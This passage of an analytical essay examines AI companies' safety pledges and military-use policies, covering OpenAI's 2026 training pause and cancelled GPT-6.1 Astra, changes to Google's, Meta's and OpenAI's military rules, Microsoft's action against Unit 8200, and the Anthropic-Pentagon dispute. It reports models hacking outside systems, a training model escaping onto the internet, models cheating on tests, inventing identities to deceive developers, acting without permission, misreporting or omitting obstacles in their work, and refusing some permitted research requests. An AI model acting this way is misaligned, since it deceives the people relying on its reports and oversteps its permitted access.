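| September 3 | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The rule seems to have had a real effect. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they moved to more secure systems. But Astra work that already met the new standards continued, as did smaller training runs and product work. OpenAI wrote the standards itself during the same weeks and decided when it had met them. It released Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical.

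OpenAI said the changes had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, but gave no figure. Experts estimated that it had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The permanent cost of monitoring is probably larger, if the 20% estimate is right.

The pause had a commercial side, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Altman said OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards. A sceptical reader in the discussion of *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggested that the real reason was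 OpenAI's weaker finances. Saving money is an unlikely motive, because OpenAI moved the idle computing power to other work. It is much more likely that OpenAI wanted to protect itself from another public break-in. Governments were also paying attention. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office covered a shutdown bill in Congress, talks at the White House and new European powers over AI companies.

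Anthropic then paused some of its own training, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. This is weak evidence that a company that slows down can influence its rivals, which Anthropic had doubted in February. Anthropic's models had also broken into outsiders' systems, and that alone could explain its decision.

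It is less clear that OpenAI was right to lift the pause when it did. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests that gave models a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But on September 28 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the released Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so either set of results could misrepresent how it behaves in real use.

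Another incident tested OpenAI's new procedures. In August the company had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On September 20 a research model in training found a way onto the internet and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff may have classed the alert as less serious, in which case the 30-minute rule did not apply. Otherwise they took far longer than OpenAI had said it expected. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

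### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

A week after that incident, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing long, demanding tasks alone, and less likely to give up when a task became hard. But it was also more deceptive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that it sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy.

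OpenAI did not cite a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which she called extremely high in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, but OpenAI named no score the model had needed to reach. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would apply the same standard next time.

The timing made the decision worse for OpenAI's business, because its annual developer conference opened the next day. The company has often used the conference to show new products in a market where it competes closely with Anthropic. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. But the harm was limited, because OpenAI still had a new flagship in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks, and it planned to build later versions on the same base model as 6.1.

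Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a way of making the technology sound powerful, but he doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A stronger alternative explanation is that OpenAI was already in trouble. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the company's agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. After that, releasing a model that was worse at staying within its limits would have been legally as well as ethically reckless. Federal pressure mostly pushed against such caution. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had mocked calls for AI guardrails and said that all AI needed was a strong and smart president.

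The cancellation also made commercial sense. A customer that pays for an AI agent to work unsupervised for hours needs to know what the agent did, and a model that lies about it is a bad product. Because OpenAI's safety standard and its commercial interest largely favored the same choice, the decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were honest with customers but dangerous to everyone else.

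The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's next release, appeared on November 17, seven weeks after the company cancelled GPT-6.1. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work, a passage Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That is close to one of the faults that led to the cancellation. The new model may have been much better than 6.1 and only slightly worse than 6, which would justify releasing it, or OpenAI may have become less strict under pressure to launch something. Outsiders cannot tell which without comparable scores for all three models.

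### Why some of them held

Of these promises, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI held up best under pressure, because two attorneys general insisted on it and could have taken the company to court. Investors had billions of dollars at stake in the restructuring, and OpenAI had already announced that it would end the nonprofit's control. The caps on returns had the same legal standing, but the attorneys general accepted shares in exchange for them.

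No official had comparable power over the held-back launches, where it matters more who would likely be harmed. If Mythos had helped criminals, or GPT-6.1 had lied to paying customers, Anthropic and OpenAI would have suffered within weeks. The studies of Responsible Care found the same pattern among chemical companies. Denying a research team chips might make AI more dangerous years later, but no customer would notice, and nobody could trace the harm back to that decision.

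How easily a company can break a promise also depends on its form. Somebody has to approve a launch on a particular day, so a safety team can object and journalists can ask what happened. OpenAI's managers could break the computing promise through dozens of small decisions to give chips to products that needed them urgently, without anyone deciding to abandon it. If a named executive had been required to sign a quarterly figure for the computing provided, the company would have had to make that decision openly.

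Holding back a model is also easier when the company has another good one to sell and expects the delay to be short. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4.6 while it restricted Mythos, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave up even less in 2019, when it first famously refused to release a model, GPT-2, because it had no commercial product at the time, and it released the full model within nine months. None of these companies has yet held back its only competitive model for a long time while a rival took its customers.

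The public record probably makes companies look more restrained than they are, because they have good reason to announce a cancelled launch and to keep quiet about releasing a model over their safety team's objections. Jackson credited OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 but thought it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company, since trailing competitors such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have strong incentives to release models despite safety concerns. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

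## Bans on military use from 2018 to 2025

A government that judges whether AI models are safe may also want to buy them for its armed forces. Several AI companies have promised to refuse some or all of that business. Such a promise can cost a company more than delaying a model's release by a few weeks, because a customer it turns away may never come back.

### Project Maven and Google's list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google supplied some of the technology, and many employees feared it would help the military choose whom to attack. In April 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned in May. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and a week later, on June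 7, it published its AI principles.

Google's principles listed seven aims and, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

The list still allowed military work, and Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The list may not even have ruled out Maven, because Google could have argued that labelling objects in a video does not "directly facilitate injury to people". Staff protests had already ended the contract before Google published the list, and so achieved more than its wording guaranteed.

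A few months later, in October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The principles were not the only reason, because Google also lacked some of the security certifications. Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data analysis company, now supplies its main software. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the US used Palantir's Maven in the war against Iran.

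### OpenAI deletes two words

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The revised policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change, which OpenAI had not announced.

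OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy, but that does not explain why it deleted "military and warfare", which was already readable. It later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new wording made it possible "to have these discussions". This second reason is more believable. It is also reasonable, since a blanket ban could stop a company from helping a military defend its computers, work that few critics of Maven had objected to.

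But the new wording left much unclear. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a company could now support a military's operational systems as long as it avoided weapons development "narrowly defined". OpenAI would not say whether its rule against harm covered all military use. A year earlier, it had also declined to say whether it would enforce the old ban. Custom chatbots on its site suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork, though this may not have counted as an activity with a high risk of physical harm.

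### Meta keeps its ban and makes exceptions

Meta lets people download its Llama models and sets rules for them through a licence. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* barred uses that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, the day before the US presidential election, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and security agencies and their contractors. One example was a version by the company Scale AI for military tasks, namely "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

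Meta kept its ban on military use. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats the earlier wording and adds activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons. Meta allows for exceptions in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which invites government agencies to write in about prohibited uses they have in mind and says the company will consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". By September 2025 the approved users included Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) then added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

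Meta is entitled to waive its own licence terms, and its ban still covers every military it has not approved. But anyone could see OpenAI's change by comparing the two versions of its policy, whereas someone who reads only the Llama licence would conclude that no military may use the model. Neither of Meta's announcements named a military use that remained prohibited for approved governments. Both said that the countries using AI were responsible for deploying it ethically and lawfully, which leaves those countries to decide what Meta had previously decided in its policy.

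Clegg argued that the world would settle on an open AI standard, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. Meta also had self-interested reasons. Gizmodo noted that the announcement followed reports of Chinese military use of Llama, which embarrassed the company and showed that its ban could do little to stop people who had already downloaded the model. Meyer (2024) connected the move to export rules, which Meta would not want Washington to apply to open models.

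### What Google removed in 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of barred applications from its *AI Principles*. An earlier edition had already added a warning that the list "may evolve".

| What Google would not pursue, 2018 | What took its place, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | A similar test for all its work: "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
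| Weapons, and any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Nothing |
| Technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing on surveillance, only a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| Technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "Appropriate" oversight and due diligence to align its work with those principles, and also with "user goals" and "social responsibility" |

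Rewriting the first clause changed little, because it had always let Google weigh benefits against risks. The second clause was a real prohibition. If a defence ministry had asked Google to build software that picks out people in drone footage for attack, Google would have had to refuse under the 2018 text, however good the ministry's reasons. Under its current *AI Principles*, Google would weigh the benefits and risks and could accept. The fourth clause survives in a weaker form, because Google now lists human rights alongside the user's goals and does not say which takes priority when the user is an army.

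Google's 2018 AI principles said the company would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something specially for a customer, and the 2025 version kept this almost unchanged. In practice, this makes it easier for Google to sell a military the same cloud services it sells everyone else than to build a targeting system for it.

Google explained the change in a blog post about its annual responsibility report, *Responsible AI*. It cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and human rights. It said companies and governments that share these values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google did not mention in the post that it had removed its list of barred applications.

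The argument about democracies is serious, but it supports a narrower change than the one Google made. If authoritarian states will build AI weapons anyway, democratic countries are worse defended when their most capable companies refuse to build them. Google could have allowed weapons work for democratic governments and kept the ban for everyone else. The argument also doesn't explain why Google dropped the surveillance clause, which only ruled out surveillance that broke international norms.

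Human Rights Watch objected to Google's removal of the ban, saying that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for life-and-death decisions on the battlefield and that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Amnesty International warned that AI could be used for surveillance and killing on a vast scale. The point about voluntary principles is hard to dispute, because Google needed nobody's permission to remove the ban.

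### Was it the new administration?

Donald Trump returned to office two weeks before Google's announcement and immediately rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. The timing is weak evidence that Google was trying to please the new government, and the conduct of similar companies suggests that it was not.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all began allowing military customers while Biden was president, and Google was the last of the four to allow them. Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Google gave competition between countries as its reason, but its rivals' contracts are evidence of competition between companies.

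Google had also expanded its defence business well before the election. In 2021 it and Amazon won Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. In 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. None of this clearly breached the 2018 list, because the principal purpose of ordinary cloud storage is not to cause injury, but it made the list increasingly awkward to defend. The staff who had won in 2018 had also lost their leverage. When employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count.

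Most likely, Google wanted defence work its rivals were already taking, and the change of government affected when it said so. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Companies rarely enforce a usage policy against a military, at least in public. Microsoft enforced its policy in September 2025 against Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency.

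In January 2025, newspapers reported that the Israeli military relied on Microsoft's technology in the Gaza war, and employees protested. Microsoft reviewed its own records, hired an outside firm to investigate further, and interviewed dozens of staff. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms.

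On August 6, The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*, an investigation with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022. Leaked files showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units. Sources in the unit said that officers had used the calls to research bombing targets in Gaza and that the system had prevented attacks on Israelis.

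Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith applied Microsoft's standard terms of service, which forbid all customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company did not have to write a new rule for Israel.

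Microsoft disabled the storage and AI subscriptions involved but kept the rest of its relationship with Israel's defence ministry. In its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company says it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud storage and AI, including translation, and still helps to protect Israel's networks.

The surveillance probably continued. By the time Microsoft acted, Unit 8200 had already moved the data out of the Netherlands and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprinted the Guardian's follow-up. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli military officials said they had backed everything up and lost no operational capability.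 JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* later reported that some of Israel's defence computing had moved to Amazon and Google, and that the defence ministry would probably renew its Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. A promise like this has limited effect when rivals have not made it too. Microsoft kept its own servers out of the programme and gave up some revenue, while its competitors gained business.

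Berger, a legal scholar, thinks companies should sometimes do this anyway. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and a spy agency under pressure for failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023 is unlikely to restrain itself, so the supplier may be the only check left. But he also sees a danger in letting a private company decide which intelligence programmes a state may run. A supplier could cut off a lawful programme as easily as an abusive one, and governments that fear this will stop relying on foreign suppliers. Smith's answer was that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and chooses what it sells. That argument is adequate for one contract but weaker if a country's intelligence service has nowhere else to keep its files.

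### What a supplier can see

The Guardian's sources found the misuse, which Microsoft's own checks had missed. Smith acknowledged this and thanked the newspaper, saying its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, cites the episode as evidence that Microsoft's human rights checks do not work and that the company may be missing other cases.

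How much a supplier can see depends mostly on where its product runs. If a customer runs a model on its own machines, the developer cannot see how it is used. Meta says it cannot see the prompts or outputs of downloaded Llama models, and it promotes this to governments as an advantage, because they can run Llama at "various levels of classification" without sending sensitive data to an AI company. Microsoft also cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what happens in the Israeli government's cloud systems on other companies' infrastructure. When a model reaches an agency through a contractor, as Claude did through Palantir, the developer may have to rely partly on what the contractor tells it.

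Unit 8200 stored its recordings on Microsoft's servers, but neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at them, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't look at their content during this kind of investigation. The same promise protects hospitals and newspapers, and Microsoft could hardly keep it only for customers it trusted.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because an employee with a government security clearance may be forbidden to tell the company what the government is doing with its product. The Guardian reported that Microsoft told engineers on the project not to mention Unit 8200 by name. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, headquarters later investigated whether its Israeli office had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and the office's head left in 2026.

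Even with access to the content, a company could not always tell whether a customer was breaking its rules. A request to translate one phone call looks the same whether an army is searching for a hostage or recording a whole population. The scale of the collection and the choice of people to record broke Microsoft's rule, and Microsoft could not have learned either from a single file or request.

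Customer privacy does not fully explain why Microsoft missed this. The second review relied only on the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and these were enough to support the Guardian's account. Much of that evidence must have existed during the first review, which focused on whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza. Microsoft says it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, but leaked documents suggest that some of its engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Those engineers may not have passed on what they knew, or may not have been asked about it.

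A supplier can therefore learn a lot without reading a customer's files if it compares the storage the customer buys with the customer's stated purpose and makes it safe for staff to speak up. Microsoft has started to do some of this. It is tightening its reviews before signing national security contracts and re-examining how it handles staff security clearances in some countries, and it has opened an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's final report does not mention the departures from the Israeli office.

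Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading AI developers examined in 2023 published rules on how customers could use their models, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules.

Few of a supplier's staff can see how its products are used on a classified network, and none can speak freely about it, so the company depends mainly on the terms the customer has agreed to in writing. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over such terms in 2026.

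## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the Claude models for anything the law allowed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In March 2026 the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from certain government systems and contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, and Judge Rita Lin ruled for it in one of them. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, and the two sides dispute little of it. The documents use two names for the Defense Department because the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.

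### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a two-year contract in July 2025.

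That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" term, which would let it use Claude for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by Anthropic. Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

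On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a requirement for every company selling AI services to the Pentagon. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for those services. The order appeared under a heading that contrasted "Hard-Nosed Realism" with "Utopian Idealism" and favored the former.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March. Lin described these private talks as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Both sides were blunter in public. The press quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance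 and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

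Anthropic refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

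Anthropic had loosened its pause commitment on the day of the ultimatum, but that same week it kept another promise under much heavier pressure. The promise it kept was narrower and easier to check, and Anthropic could keep it without stopping its own work, although it expected to lose customers.

### Two exceptions, with different reasons

Amodei refused mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. He wrote that it is "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. He said current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

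His main reason for refusing fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement, is that today's models are too unreliable and could endanger American troops as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

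Anthropic's reasons for the two promises differ, and this affects how long each promise will last. A more capable model would not weaken the case against mass surveillance and would probably strengthen it, because it would be a more effective surveillance tool. But if models became reliable enough and the Pentagon set up proper oversight, Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing autonomous weapons would no longer apply. Anthropic has not said what test would show that these conditions had been met, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to changing its mind.

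The reasons overlap a little. Amodei also told Michael that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. He wrote that autonomous weapons lack the judgement of trained troops, which is partly an ethical point.

### How much the red lines allowed

A red line is a use or action that a company says it will not allow under any circumstances. Anthropic's two red lines still allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in many ways. Amodei said the military was using it extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

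People who oppose military AI could reasonably object that Anthropic prohibited the least likely uses and allowed the ones that already mattered in war. Suppose Claude goes through intelligence reports, proposes 200 targets and ranks them, and an officer approves each one after a few seconds' reading. Because a person approves each target, this would not be a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition. But the model's mistakes could still kill people, and the officer would have little chance of catching them. The unreliability Amodei cited against autonomous weapons is also a reason to worry about this use, though a careful human check would reduce the danger.

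Anthropic's surveillance exception has a similar gap because it protects only Americans. It would not prohibit an American agency from using Claude to search the phone calls of a whole foreign population. Microsoft's terms, which the company enforced against Unit 8200, protected civilians anywhere.

Anthropic responds that it deliberately left these decisions to the government. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. This makes the company's position more consistent, but also means it took little responsibility for how the military used Claude within the two limits.

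Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon respected the two exceptions. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the scoring cannot block an answer. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected a government mission. That supports its claim that they hindered the military little, but it is also consistent with the military having ignored them.

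### The designation and its costs

On March 2, the first working day after the announcement, Michael signed a four-page memorandum setting out the risk. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

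On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat to national security. He was still negotiating two days later, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Agencies with no part in the dispute also stopped using Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

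The dispute threatened to cost Anthropic far more than its $200 million contract. Most of the estimated loss came from the government's attempt to stop other companies from dealing with it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to do this, and that a designation could affect only their work on Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded the point, but by then customers had spent weeks unsure who was right.

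In practice, Anthropic avoided the most severe effects of these measures. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the two laws. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the rulings together meant that contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it.

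Anthropic grew quickly under these conditions, and its valuation reportedly passed $900 billion. The D.C. Circuit mentioned this figure when it doubted that the designation had badly damaged the company's reputation. Lin had given such evidence little weight because the growth came after she blocked the wider measures. Anthropic's growth shows that a fast-growing AI company can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could have survived a ban on dealing with any company that supplies the military.

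The government kept working with Anthropic in other ways. In April, senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, the restricted model with strong hacking abilities, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and voters can remove the people in charge. A supplier that adds its own limits is governing without being elected, which was Friedman's complaint about socially responsible executives. This argument has some force against Anthropic's surveillance exception, because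 Amodei accepted that some of what he refused to support was legal. He also noted that members of both parties in Congress had opposed buying such records, but Congress had not banned it.

Anthropic replied that it claimed power only over its own product, not over the military. Amodei and Lin both accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose suppliers who shared its views. This argument holds as long as the Pentagon can buy a comparable model elsewhere. If every leading AI company set the same limits, their refusals would have almost the same effect as a law that nobody had voted for. That was not the case in February 2026, when Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers.

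A second, practical argument is that commanders need to know a system will work when they use it, and a model trained to refuse some tasks may refuse the wrong one. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a phone call during an attack is a poor way to provide it, and Michael took the offer as Anthropic claiming the right to approve operations.

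The Pentagon cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not explain the remark, so the executive may have doubted that the use was legal, or only that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Neither incident comes close to sabotage, but both give some support to the worry about unpredictable refusals.

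Michael also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that the installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government produced no evidence against this and instead raised the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Its remaining argument was a loss of trust in Anthropic, which its lawyers blamed partly on the company's criticism of the Pentagon in the press.

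A military has good reason to stop buying from a supplier it distrusts, but it is less clear why the Pentagon needed more than its ordinary power to end a contract, especially since Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. The government answered that ending its own contracts would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention this reason.

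### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a system that scores citizens on their behaviour. The contract nevertheless includes an "all lawful purposes" clause. Critics said the wording was too weak. The easiest way to judge it is to compare each clause with what the law already required.

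| Subject | As announced on February 28 | Added on March 2 | Does it forbid anything the law allows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational needs and safety protocols | Nothing | No |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Nothing | No, unless those rules are later loosened and the contract keeps the old ones |
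| High-stakes decisions | The system will not make decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Nothing | No, with the same exception |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies | Not at first, but yes after the amendment |
| Policing inside the US | Only as the law permits | Nothing | No |
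| Intelligence agencies | Nothing specific | The Pentagon affirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement | Yes, until they sign one |

The surveillance clause changed most. The February wording mainly repeated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and the laws on intelligence gathering. It might not have stopped the Pentagon from buying millions of Americans' location records and using a model to build profiles from them, which Amodei gave as an example of mass surveillance that the law allows. The March wording covers bought data directly, so it forbids this.

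OpenAI's amendment still leaves some room for argument. It covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that it does not apply to Americans whose data turns up while analysts are looking for someone else. It also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might claim that it allows any legal surveillance. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the amendment pointless, but OpenAI could have avoided the question by leaving the phrase out.

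The weapons clause did not change. It forbids autonomous use only where existing rules require human control, so the Pentagon decides much of what the clause forbids by writing its own policy. The contract cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires thorough testing of autonomous systems but does not ban them. Anthropic wanted a ban until the technology and oversight improved, while OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's existing rules.

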